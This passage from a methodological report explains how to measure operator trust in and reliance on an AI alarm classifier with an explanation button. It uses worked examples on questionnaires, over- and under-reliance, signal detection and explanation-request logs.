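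Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale on AI with 1,485 people, who each watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One of the two systems performed well and the other failed. The bad chatbot claimed, for example, that 50 is bigger than 5,000. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, a gap of about two standard deviations. So the scale distinguishes an AI that works from one that plainly doesn't. It is less certain whether it can detect the much smaller change that an explanation might cause. The participants also only watched the systems and didn't use them.

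Madsen and Gregor's human-computer trust scale, also from 2000, has 25 items in five equal groups: reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. Its alpha is high (0.94), but Hoffman and colleagues would rather call personal attachment "liking", and they think the scale measures people's understanding of a system as much as their trust. If the explanation button raised the five understandability items by 0.6 points and left the other twenty unchanged, the average score would rise by 0.12, and the company might report an increase in trust when operators had only said that the AI was easier to follow.

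Hoffman and colleagues built their scale for explainable AI mostly from items in older scales. They infer that it is reliable because its items resemble those in the Jian scale and in Madsen and Gregor's, both of which had proved highly reliable. They assume that it is valid because most existing scales contain similar items. This overlap is a reasonable argument for trying the scale, but it can't show that these eight items together are reliable or valid. The objection that Hoffman and colleagues raise against Madsen and Gregor's scale also applies to their own items on speed and liking.

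McKnight and colleagues' questionnaire, developed for online shops, separates trusting beliefs (that the seller is competent, benevolent and honest) from trusting intentions, such as being willing to depend on the seller's advice. This is useful because an operator may believe that the AI is competent and still not intend to follow it on a gas alarm. Benevolence fits an alarm classifier less well, since software doesn't wish anyone well or ill. One solution is to ask about the AI's engineers instead. A study covered in the systematic review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* did this and found that people who thought a system explainable also rated its engineers higher on ability, benevolence and integrity.

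The shortest questionnaires have one or two questions, such as "Do you trust it?" and "Are you prepared to rely on it?" Operators can answer these many times in a shift. However, Scharowski and colleagues consider single questions a poor way to measure something as complex as trust, and results are hard to compare between studies when researchers write their own questions.

### Trust and distrust

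Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale because the two had a correlation of about −0.95 in their data. Many researchers therefore reverse-score the five distrust items and average all twelve items. Scharowski and colleagues found a weaker correlation of −0.70, and a model with separate trust and distrust scores fitted their data better than one with a single score. Trust also correlated moderately with positive emotions (0.41), while distrust had almost no correlation with them (−0.17).

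On the two-dimensional view, low trust means expecting little good from a system, and distrust means expecting harm, so an operator can have high trust and high distrust at once. She may rely on the AI for pump alarms but double-check everything it reports about the gas detectors, which is probably the right approach if it is good at the first and bad at the second. Suppose she learns this from the explanations, and her answers rise by 0.3 points on all twelve items of the Jian scale. Once the distrust items are reversed, the changes nearly cancel out, and the combined score rises by only 0.05.

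Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the evidence for two dimensions. The five distrust items are also the only negatively worded ones, and people sometimes misread or skip over negative wording, which can make a questionnaire appear to measure two things when it measures one. Visser and colleagues favour the two-dimensional view, but they cite a complaint that work on it mostly repeats common-sense assumptions instead of testing them. Even so, the company loses nothing by reporting the two scores separately, since readers can still combine them. If it reported only an average, readers couldn't recover the separate scores.

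### Trust in a label and trust in the system

An operator can rate "I trust this label" and "I trust this system" differently. An explanation that reveals a broken sensor should lower her trust in that label, but it may raise her trust in the system because she has seen that she can use explanations to find its mistakes. A questionnaire at the end of the session would miss the drop in trust in the label, and a rating of each label could miss the rise in trust in the system.

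If operators rate every label, the rating has to be a single question, since answering the eight-item scale after each of 60 alarms would mean 480 answers. These ratings let the company check whether operators trust right labels more than wrong ones. But stopping to rate a label may make operators think harder about it than they would at work. A compromise is to ask the single question after each of 12 alarms that the company has picked in advance, the same ones for both groups, and to use the full scale after every twentieth alarm. The analysis then has to account for the fact that ratings from the same operator are not independent.

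### When to ask

Hoffman and colleagues intend their trust scale for people who have used a system for some time, and advise against giving it immediately after an explanation. Someone who has just read a fluent explanation of bearing wear is likely to rate the explanation instead of the system. Hoffman and colleagues also recommend measuring trust repeatedly, because one surprising error can undo trust that took a long time to build.

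Badly timed trust ratings are more misleading when operators open explanations with a button. If the rating box appeared whenever an operator closed an explanation, the company would collect ratings only from operators who had asked for one, often about labels they already doubted. The 200 operators without the button would have no comparable moment to give a rating. Both groups should therefore rate their trust at the same fixed points, whether or not anyone has just opened an explanation.

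A baseline rating, taken before the experiment starts, shows how much operators already trust the AI. The company's operators have used it, so they can rate it from experience, whereas newcomers could rate only their expectations. The experiment still needs the group without the button, because trust often changes with use. In *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024), people used a system that turns ordinary questions into database queries, with explanations at three levels of detail. Scores on the Jian scale fell over the course of the study, and fell least at the middle level. The drop more likely came from people seeing the system make mistakes than from the explanations, but a researcher couldn't tell that from the change over time alone.

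The same questionnaire may also measure different things before and after use. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) started from Lee and See's theory and arrived at 14 items on two dimensions for initial trust, but 11 items on three dimensions for trust after a task. Subtracting one score from the other can therefore be misleading, and it is safer to compare the two groups' final scores while controlling for the baseline. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) likewise controlled for people's general trust in AI. When the AI was directly biased against a protected group, explanations left most trust ratings unchanged but lowered people's opinion of how well the system worked, as one would hope.

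### Other reasons for a high rating

Some people tend to agree with any statement they are given, which is called acquiescence. An operator who answers 4 to all eight items of Hoffman and colleagues' scale without thinking about them, including the reverse-scored item about being wary, scores 3.75. On a scale with equal numbers of positive and negative items, she would score exactly 3. Acquiescence therefore makes trust look higher than it is, but it shouldn't create a difference between the groups, because random assignment should spread such operators evenly across them.

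Random assignment does not separate trust from liking the AI or finding it easy to use if the explanation button affects those too. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, an automated aid got higher trust ratings when it revealed more about its reasoning, and its usability ratings rose by about the same amount. People may trust a system more because it is easy to use, or both questionnaires may partly measure how satisfied they are.

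The same ambiguity affects studies of understanding. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added explanations written by a language model to charts showing how an AI reached its decisions. The text raised trust ratings by 0.255 points. Nearly all of this rise (0.239) went together with a rise in how well people felt they understood the AI, and the remaining 0.016 was indistinguishable from zero. The text may have made people feel they understood the AI, which then led them to trust it more. But people rated both their trust and their own understanding, so a general good impression could also have raised both ratings.

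In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people answered a five-point questionnaire before and after seeing explanations of an optimisation program. Their ratings rose for the program's reliability and their trust in it, but also for "propensity to trust", a person's general readiness to trust automation. An explanation of one program is unlikely to change that, so people may just have answered more favourably the second time. The company can guard against this by including a few questions that the button should not affect, such as how well the alarm horn works. If those ratings also differ between the groups, the button has probably improved operators' mood.

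Ratings near either end of a scale also have little room to change. If operators without the button already averaged 4.7 out of 5, the button could raise the average by at most 0.3, and many operators would already be at the maximum. The same problem occurs at the bottom of the scale in Scharowski and colleagues' data. The car that seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian averaged 1.52 out of 7 on a second trust questionnaire, so a more dangerous car could hardly have scored much lower. An average of 3.50 could rise or fall substantially.

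Rewriting the questionnaire to avoid these problems may change what it measures. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the items of the scale they use, often by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence", and few check the altered version. Even that change may matter, because people judge a technology partly by its name. Dropping items that seem irrelevant, or offering five possible answers instead of seven, changes the instrument further. With 400 operators, the company can at least check whether answers to the items in its version are still consistent with one another, and publish the answers to each item.

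Some researchers have given up on questionnaires. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) lists criticisms that they are unreliable, open to bias and easy to misread, and it measures reliance instead. This avoids those problems, but reliance is not the same thing as trust.

### What a rise from 3.50 to 3.62 means

Suppose the 200 operators without the button average 3.50 on the trust questionnaire and the 200 with it average 3.62. To judge the difference of 0.12 points, the company needs to know how much operators differ from one another. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.80 in both groups. This is realistic, because the spread that Scharowski and colleagues found on their seven-point scale corresponds to about 0.8 or 0.9 on a five-point one. The standardised effect, known as Cohen's *d*, is the difference divided by the standard deviation:

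*d* = (3.62 − 3.50) / 0.80 = 0.15

The standard error shows how far the difference would typically vary by chance if the company repeated the experiment with other operators:

standard error = 0.80 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.08

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference:

0.12 ± 1.96 × 0.08 = −0.04 to 0.28

In standardised units, the interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.35. The data are therefore compatible with a slight fall in trust, no effect, or a rise more than twice as large as the one observed. The company can't claim that the button raised trust or that it made no difference, because the interval includes both zero and 0.35, an effect that would be worth having.

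Adjusting for operators' baseline scores would make the estimate slightly more precise. If baseline and final scores correlate at 0.6, the adjustment reduces the unexplained standard deviation from 0.80 to 0.64. If the difference stayed at 0.12, the interval would shrink to between −0.01 and 0.25. Without baseline scores, the company would need about 700 operators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.12.

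Even if the rise is real, it is small. A randomly chosen operator with the button would have about a 54% chance of scoring higher than one without it, where 50% would mean no difference. On an eight-item questionnaire, a rise of 0.12 points is about what would result if each operator moved up one step on one item, which could be the one about speed. The average would also rise by 0.12 if 24 of the 200 operators' scores rose by a full point and the rest didn't change. The means alone don't show which of these happened, or whether the operators who opened explanations are the ones whose trust rose.

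The means also don't show whether 3.62 is the right amount of trust. *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* notes that no standard links a questionnaire score to a level of trust, and no particular score corresponds to an AI that is right 80% of the time. Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a higher score doesn't mean operators now follow the AI when they should. The company should decide before the experiment how large a rise would justify installing the button, because afterwards almost any increase will look encouraging.

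### Explanations and stated trust across many studies

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), a meta-analysis, combined the results of 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.22. Differences in explainability therefore account for about 4% of the variation in trust.

The narrow interval describes only the average correlation. About 78% of the variation in the studies' results reflects real differences between the studies, and the rest is chance. The spread that Atf and Lewis report implies that the true correlation in a given setting could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.4, so the result in a particular control room may not be close to 0.20. The paper also has inconsistencies that make the exact figure less certain. For example, it describes 30 of the studies as qualitative,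 although its selection rules excluded such studies.

The company also can't use a correlation of 0.20 to predict the effect of installing a button. The usual formula would convert it to a standardised difference of about 0.4, nearly three times the 0.15 in the control room. But that formula is meant for comparing people with and without explanations. Atf and Lewis estimated how explainability and trust vary together, and people who already trust a system may well find it more explainable.

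Part of the measured link between explanations and trust may come from the questionnaires. Atf and Lewis observe that explanations raise initial trust especially when researchers define trust broadly, to include perceived transparency as well as competence, benevolence, integrity and the intention to return. An explanation nearly always makes a system seem more transparent, so scores on a questionnaire that counts transparency as part of trust will tend to rise even if operators' confidence in the AI stays the same.

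*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* covers 20 papers on explainability, averaging 285 participants each. Several found that explanations increased trust, particularly in complex visual tasks where heatmaps marked the parts of an image that influenced the AI's output. In others, trust did not improve, and some explanations slowed people down or added to their mental load, especially when several kinds appeared at once.

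## Measuring reliance and whether it is appropriate

A trust score measures what operators say about the AI. To measure whether they rely on it, the company needs the simulator's log, which records whether each operator accepted or rejected each label. There are several ways to score the log, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the "Why?" button helped.

Suppose the AI labels 80 of every 100 alarms in the log correctly and 20 incorrectly. Operators without the button accept 60 of the correct labels and 10 of the incorrect ones. Operators with the button accept 70 of the correct labels and 14 of the incorrect ones. In the table, H is the share of correct labels that operators accept, and F is the share of incorrect labels they accept.

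| Measure | Formula | Without the button | With the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | accepted labels ÷ all labels | 70% | 84% |
| Appropriate decisions | (right labels accepted + wrong labels rejected) ÷ all labels | 70% | 76% |
| Under-reliance rate | right labels rejected ÷ right labels = 1 − H | 25% | 12.5% |
| Over-reliance rate | wrong labels accepted ÷ wrong labels = F | 50% | 70% |
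| Sensitivity (d′) | z(H) − z(F) | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Response bias (c) | −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2 | −0.34 | −0.84 |

The agreement rate is the easiest measure to collect because the company doesn't need to know which labels were right, but for the same reason it is a poor measure of decision quality. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, calculate the range of decision quality that a given agreement rate allows. If the AI is right on 80 of 100 alarms and operators accept 84 labels, they could make from 64 to 96 correct decisions. The number is highest if they accept all 80 right labels and only four wrong ones, and lowest if they accept all 20 wrong labels and reject 16 right ones.

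The share of appropriate decisions does depend on whether the AI is right. When there are only two possible answers, as with these alarms, it is the same as accuracy. The button raises it from 70% to 76%, so a company that looked only at this measure would install the button. The next two rows show that the button halves under-reliance but raises over-reliance from 50% to 70%, so operators catch only six of the AI's 20 mistakes instead of ten.

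The over-reliance rate can easily be made to look small by changing its denominator. If 20 of 100 alarms have wrong labels, four extra mistakes amount to 4% of all alarms but 20% of the wrong labels. Dividing by the number of wrong labels is better for comparing interfaces, because the rate doesn't automatically shrink as the AI improves. But this leaves few decisions to measure. Each operator in the company's experiment sees only 12 wrong labels, so a single decision changes that operator's rate by more than eight percentage points.

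### When the gain becomes a loss

The button leads operators to accept ten more right labels and four more wrong ones, for a net gain of six. That gain depends on how often the AI is right. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, and operators go on accepting the same shares of right and wrong labels, the button changes the share of appropriate decisions by

12.5 × *a* − 20 × (1 − *a*) percentage points.

This is zero when *a* = 20 / 32.5, or about 62%. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the button would add about nine points. At 60% it would subtract half a point, and at 50% nearly four. Operators might grow more suspicious of a worse AI, so the real break-even point could be different. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models how people take advice from an AI, similarly concludes that a tendency to accept advice improves performance when the AI is more accurate than the person and can harm it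 when the person is more accurate.

The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. The button prevents ten mistaken rejections and causes four mistaken acceptances, so it does harm overall if a mistaken acceptance is more than two and a half times as bad as a mistaken rejection. That is quite possible if the four are gas leaks that the AI labelled as false alarms. The company should also count mistakes separately for "real fault" and "false alarm" labels, because accepting a wrong "real fault" label may only waste an engineer's time.

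Schoeffer and colleagues prove that accepting more labels at random also raises expected accuracy if the AI is right more than half the time. The company can check how much of its own gain random acceptance would produce. Operators without the button reject 30 labels, 20 right and 10 wrong. If they accepted 14 of those at random, they would make about 75 appropriate decisions, only one fewer than operators with the button. If they accepted every label, they would make 80 but catch none of the AI's mistakes.

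### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory, from psychology, distinguishes between an operator's ability to judge labels and her readiness to accept them. In the model, each label gives her an impression of how sound it is. Right labels look sounder on average, but some wrong labels look sounder than some right ones. She accepts a label if her impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong labels, and response bias (c) is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

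Both come from H and F through the function z, which converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.75) is 0.67. For operators without the button:

d′ = z(0.75) − z(0.50) = 0.67 − 0 = 0.67

c = −(0.67 + 0) / 2 = −0.34

With the button, H is 0.875 and F is 0.70, which gives:

d′ = 1.15 − 0.52 = 0.63

c = −(1.15 + 0.52) / 2 = −0.84

A d′ of zero would mean that operators accepted right and wrong labels equally often. A c of zero would mean that they were as likely to reject a right label as to accept a wrong one, and negative values mean a tendency to agree. The button has therefore lowered operators' threshold for accepting a label by half a standard deviation, with little change in how well they tell right labels from wrong ones. The company shouldn't conclude that d′ fell, because the observed difference is 0.05 and the margin of error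 would be about ±0.08 even if all the decisions were independent.

An operator who knows that the AI is usually right should lean towards accepting its labels, so a negative c is not a fault in itself. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the rule for the best threshold. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and the AI is right four times as often as it is wrong, an operator should override a label only when the evidence in front of her favours a mistake by more than four to one. If accepting a wrong label is four times as bad as rejecting a right one, the two factors cancel out and the best c is zero. The paper treats the AI's errors as the signal to detect, which reverses the sign of c, so anyone comparing studies has to check which convention each uses.

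These formulas don't work when an operator accepts all or none of the labels of one kind, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. With only 12 wrong labels per operator, this will happen often. The usual remedies raise rates of 0 slightly and lower rates of 1 slightly. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding 0.5 to the number of labels accepted and 1 to the total, so an operator who accepted none of the 12 would get 0.5 / 13, or about 4%. The company should also calculate d′ for each operator and then average, or fit a model that allows operators to differ. Pooling the decisions of cautious and trusting operators, as in the table above, usually understates how well individual operators judge labels.

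A rise in d′ does not have to mean that people catch more errors, and only H and F themselves show whether they do. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students accepted or rejected an automated aid's choice of uncrewed vehicle on 200 missions, and the aid was right 75% of the time. When the aid displayed more of its reasoning, d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15. Nearly all the improvement came from right advice, which students accepted 91% of the time instead of 86%. They rejected wrong advice 73% of the time instead of 72%. Their bias towards agreeing also grew, from −0.25 to −0.39.

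Schoeffer and colleagues propose another measure of quality, which needs no assumptions about normal curves. It scores operators' accuracy from 0, the worst possible at their agreement rate, to 1, the best possible. In the control room, the score falls from 0.50 to 0.375 with the button. But people who accepted labels at random would score 0.30 at an agreement rate of 70% and 0.20 at 84%. Part of the fall comes from agreeing more often, so this measure doesn't fully separate quality from agreement rate either.

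### Advice on used cars

Mishra and colleagues' experiment with used-car prices, published in November 2026, shows how these measures work on real data. The researchers assigned 60 people to each of four displays. One showed only the AI's overall verdict on whether the price was reasonable. Another added the AI's separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications. The other two showed the same information with written explanations. Each person judged 16 listings from a pool of 64, for which three car experts had decided the right answers without seeing the AI's advice. The explanations appeared automatically, and people made one decision per car with the advice already on the screen.

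The researchers had preregistered a one-sided test of whether explanations improved accuracy, and the improvement was significant (p = 0.025, threshold 0.05). A two-sided test, which also allows for harm, would have been borderline. With explanations, people followed right advice 74.6% of the time instead of 69.9% and overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time instead of 40.0%, so d′ rises from 0.27 to 0.35 and c falls from −0.39 to −0.49. The change in d′ could easily be due to chance, and the researchers found no sign that the effect of explanations on following advice depended on whether the advice was right.

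Explanations may have changed how often people overrode wrong advice, even though the difference was not statistically significant. The estimate is imprecise because only a quarter of the decisions involved wrong advice. The data are compatible with explanations cutting the odds of an override by about 30% or raising them by 20%. An experiment designed mainly to test whether explanations help people catch errors needs many more wrong outputs than one that only measures accuracy.

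The contrast is clearer between the barest display and the fullest one, which combined the separate verdicts with explanations. Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. People followed right advice more often (77.4% instead of 67.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% instead of 43.8%). For each percentage point they gained in following right advice, they lost 0.88 points in overriding wrong advice. They would have lost exactly one point if they had become more agreeable to right and wrong advice equally. Across all four displays, people overrode the AI in 30.5% of decisions, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Anyone who accepted all the advice would have been right 75% of the time.

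### Measures that need a first decision

The measures in this group, unlike the earlier ones, show whether a label changed an operator's mind. They require the two-step workflow, in which the operator first decides alone.

A hypothetical two-step version of the experiment ends with the same final decisions. Before operators see the AI's labels, their decisions match 56 of the 80 correct labels and 8 of the 20 wrong ones, where they make the same mistake as the AI. In the remaining 36 cases they disagree with the AI, which is right in 24 of them, while the operators are right in 12. The example assumes that no operator changes a decision that matches the AI's label.

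| | Without the button | With the button |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a right label (out of 24) | 4 | 14 |
| Switched to a wrong label (out of 12) | 2 | 6 |
| Switching rate | 17% | 56% |
| Relative AI reliance | 17% | 58% |
| Relative self-reliance | 83% | 50% |

The switching rate is the share of disagreements in which operators change their decision to match the AI. It shows influence more directly than the agreement rate does, but it still lumps together good and bad changes of mind. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, split it into two measures:

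relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the first decision was wrong and the advice right

relative self-reliance = right first decisions kept ÷ cases where the first decision was right and the advice wrong

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and an ideal operator would score 1 on each. In the example, the button more than tripled relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance from 0.83 to 0.50. The over-reliance rate partly obscured this drop because it also counted wrong labels that matched operators' own earlier mistakes. Eight of the ten wrong labels that operators accepted without the button were of this kind, so the AI had misled them only twice, compared with six times with the button.

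Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the AI agrees with the person's first decision because it is impossible to tell whom the person relied on. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the same point. This removes 64 of the 100 alarms from the analysis, including the eight on which the AI agreed with an operator's mistake. An explanation that revealed a broken sensor might have led operators to correct those mistakes too, but neither measure would include the corrections. The two measures also depend on who is deciding. An expert's few wrong first decisions are likely to be on hard alarms, so her relative AI reliance is not directly comparable with a newcomer's.

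Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Everyone classified each of 16 reviews alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Highlights raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without highlights and 69.5% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Stated trust was practically the same in both groups.

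Schemmer and colleagues argue that people did not simply follow the AI more, since that would also have significantly reduced relative self-reliance. Their data are too imprecise to show this. Their figures imply that the true change in relative self-reliance could lie anywhere between a fall of about 10 points and a rise of about 5. A fall of 9 points, as large as the rise in relative AI reliance, would fit the results. Any study that infers better judgement from one significant change and one non-significant one has the same problem, and should test directly whether the two changes differ.

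The two measures can also move the other way. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, 126 people classified images, and showing explanations together with the AI's confidence scores raised relative self-reliance but lowered relative AI reliance. People rejected more bad advice, but also more good advice. The confidence scores may account for some or all of the effect.

When the AI gives a number rather than a label, there is no clear line between accepting and rejecting. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that, of the common measures, only weight of advice extends to such cases. Its formula is

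weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Suppose an operator expects a pump to last another 100 hours, the AI predicts 60, and she settles on 70. Her weight of advice is (70 − 100) / (60 − 100), or 0.75, so she moved three-quarters of the way toward the AI's prediction. The measure is undefined if the prediction equals her first estimate, and it becomes unstable if the two are close. If she had started at 61 and finished at 58, it would be 3. Averages can be ambiguous too, since 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway or that half the operators adopted the AI's number and the rest ignored it. Like the agreement rate, weight of advice doesn't depend on whether the advice was good.

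### One term, several definitions

Researchers use the words "over-reliance" and "appropriate reliance" for different things. In April 2026, Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found three views behind their measures. Ten experiments took what the review calls the traditional view, which compares only the AI's advice with the final decision. Ten took Schemmer and colleagues' appropriateness view. The other two took a dominance view, which asks whether the technology's influence on people was beneficial or detrimental. The three views label the same events differently:

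| First decision | AI's advice | Final decision | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

The middle row is the most confusing because an operator who corrects her mistake with the AI's help has relied on it appropriately in two of the views but has over-relied on it, though beneficially, in the third. The calculations also differ, since the dominance view uses odds ratios and the appropriateness view uses proportions (*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, 2024).

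Measures of over-reliance can share a name but give different results because they divide by different totals. Operators with the button accept 14 of 20 wrong labels, an over-reliance rate of 70%. If the company counts only the cases where their first decision was right, they abandon that decision in 6 of 12, or 50%. The formula that Raees and Papangelis list for over-reliance divides the same six cases by all 36 disagreements, which gives 17%. A reader who saw two of these figures in different studies could easily think that one group of operators was far more gullible.

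Schoeffer and colleagues instead define over-reliance by the overall acceptance rate, as accepting advice more often than it is right. The AI's advice is right 80% of the time, so by this definition operators without the button under-rely, accepting 70% of it, and those with the button over-rely, accepting 84%. Papers also differ on what "appropriate reliance" means. Mishra and colleagues use it for the accuracy of each final decision. Schemmer and colleagues use it only when people do better with the AI than either the people or the AI do alone. The control-room operators don't meet this definition with or without the button, because they do no better than the AI alone, which would be right on 80 alarms.

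The clearest approach is to define over-reliance as accepting wrong output, as this report does, and to print the formula next to the figure. The other measures can appear beside it under their own names.

### Mistaken reliance and failure to tell cases apart

These definitions can also lead to contradictory advice. Operators with the button make 76 right decisions, fewer than the AI alone, which suggests they should follow it more, but they also accept 70% of its wrong labels, which suggests they should follow it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, trace such contradictions to judging reliance by hindsight. When an operator accepts a label because everything she could see favoured it, and the label turns out to be wrong, the usual measure counts her reasonable but unlucky decision as over-reliance.

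Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how often the person and the AI are right in each kind of case. A person's reliance level is the switching rate, the share of disagreements in which they follow the AI. People over-rely if their level is above the ideal decision-maker's and under-rely if it is below.

To see how this works, suppose that six of the control room's 36 disagreements involve a faulty sensor, and that the AI is wrong in all six. In the other 30 it is right 24 times, and nothing on the screen shows which 24. The comparison then needs four numbers:

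1. The baseline is the better of always following the AI (80 right decisions) and always keeping the first decision (68). Here it is 80.
2. The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's result. She overrides the AI in the six sensor cases and follows it in the other 30, which gives 30 right decisions. Adding the 56 alarms on which the operator and the AI were both right from the start makes 86.
3. The restricted benchmark is the best result she could expect if she followed the AI only as often as the operators do. Operators with the button follow it in 20 disagreements. She would override it in the six sensor cases, follow it in 20 of the others and be right on 16, and keep the first decision in the last ten and be right on two. With the same 56, that makes 80.
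4. The operators' actual result with the button is 76.

The gap between the second and third numbers is the reliance loss, caused by following the AI too often or too seldom. The gap between the third and fourth is the discrimination loss, caused by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, but they are easier to read as numbers of alarms:

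| | Without the button | With the button |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level (ideal: 83%) | 17% | 56% |
| Actual right decisions | 70 | 76 |
| Restricted benchmark | 71.6 | 80 |
| Reliance loss | 14.4 | 6 |
| Discrimination loss | 1.6 | 4 |

By this standard, operators with the button still under-rely on the AI, although they accept 70% of its wrong labels. Most of the button's benefit comes from reducing that under-reliance. The growth in discrimination loss doesn't show that operators have become worse at telling cases apart, because people who follow the AI more often have more chances to follow it in the wrong cases. If they had chosen the 20 disagreements at random, they would have lost 5.3 decisions instead of four. The company's best next step, which it would not have inferred from the 70% over-reliance rate, would be to warn operators about the sensor and encourage them to accept more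 of the other labels.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations had helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, so the original team suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. They suggest designing explanations to help people recognise where the AI is likely to fail, rather than to adjust their overall trust in it.

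The method requires a first decision, or at least a good estimate of what people would have decided alone. It also requires an estimate of how well an ideal decision-maker could do, which is hard when every case is different. If the analysis treats each question as unique, the ideal decision-maker in effect knows all the answers, so the analysis overstates how much discrimination loss people could have avoided. Guo and colleagues used this benchmark for their main results, then reached the same conclusions with a more cautious one that grouped similar cases together.

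The benchmark can also show that an experiment had little chance of finding good human-AI teamwork. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a hotel-review study by Lai and Tan in which the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by consulting the participants as well as the AI.

### The minimum to report

Raees and Papangelis found that 13 of the 22 experiments measured over-reliance but only eight measured under-reliance. Anyone who reports just one of the two can make almost any explanation look good or bad. A report on the "Why?" button should contain at least the following:

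1. The AI's accuracy in the experiment and at the plant, and the accuracy of operators working alone.
2. Four counts for each group: right labels accepted, right labels rejected, wrong labels accepted and wrong labels rejected. Readers can calculate every one-step measure from these.
3. The over-reliance and under-reliance rates, with a confidence interval for the difference between the groups on each. The intervals have to allow for the fact that each operator made many decisions.
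4. Sensitivity and response bias, with the sign convention and the correction for rates of 0 and 1.
5. The share of appropriate decisions next to what operators would achieve by accepting every label, and the AI accuracy below which the button's benefit disappears.
6. If operators made a first decision, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, with the number of cases behind each.

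## Counting explanation requests and finding out what they mean

A log of every press of the "Why?" button shows whether operators asked for explanations, which counts of accepted and rejected labels don't show. If the button leaves trust and reliance unchanged, operators may have read the explanations and found them useless, or they may never have pressed it. The log can tell these cases apart, but it can't show why operators pressed the button or left it alone, or whether they read what appeared.

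### What the log has to record

For one alarm, the simulator's log might look like this:

| Seconds | Event | On screen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Alarm appears with the label "false alarm" | Readings, label, closed panel, four alarms waiting |
| 6.2 | Operator presses "Why?" | Empty panel, explanation loading |
| 6.9 | Explanation appears | Readings, label, 40-word explanation |
| 11.4 | Operator closes the panel | Readings, label, five alarms waiting |
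| 19.0 | Operator rejects the label | Next alarm |

She waited 6.2 seconds before asking for the explanation, had it in view for 4.5 seconds and took another 7.6 seconds to decide. A log that recorded only whether she opened it would omit all three times.

The last column is easy to leave out. If the closed panel already shows a one-line summary, an operator may get what she needs without pressing the button. If she presses it and the explanation fails to load, the press shows that she wanted one, but the explanation can't have affected her decision. The number of waiting alarms shows how hurried she was. The company should also keep the exact text of each explanation. It should log the alarms on which nobody presses the button, since it can't calculate a request rate without them. It should count presses after the decision separately, because they may show curiosity or a wish to learn but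 come too late to change the decision.

### One log, several request rates

Suppose that 80 of the 200 operators with the button never use it, 90 open an explanation on four of their 60 alarms, and 30 open one on every alarm. The 90 occasional users open two of their four explanations on wrong labels, although only a fifth of all labels are wrong. Some operators press the button twice on the same alarm, which brings the total to 2,520 presses on 2,160 alarms. The company could report any of these figures:

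| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Presses per decision | 2,520 ÷ 12,000 | 21% |
| Request rate (decisions with an explanation opened) | 2,160 ÷ 12,000 | 18% |
| Request rate among requesters | 2,160 ÷ 7,200 | 30% |
| Request rate of the median operator | 4 ÷ 60 | 7% |
| Operators who opened at least one explanation | 120 ÷ 200 | 60% |
| Request rate on wrong labels | 540 ÷ 2,400 | 22.5% |
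| Request rate on right labels | 1,620 ÷ 9,600 | 17% |

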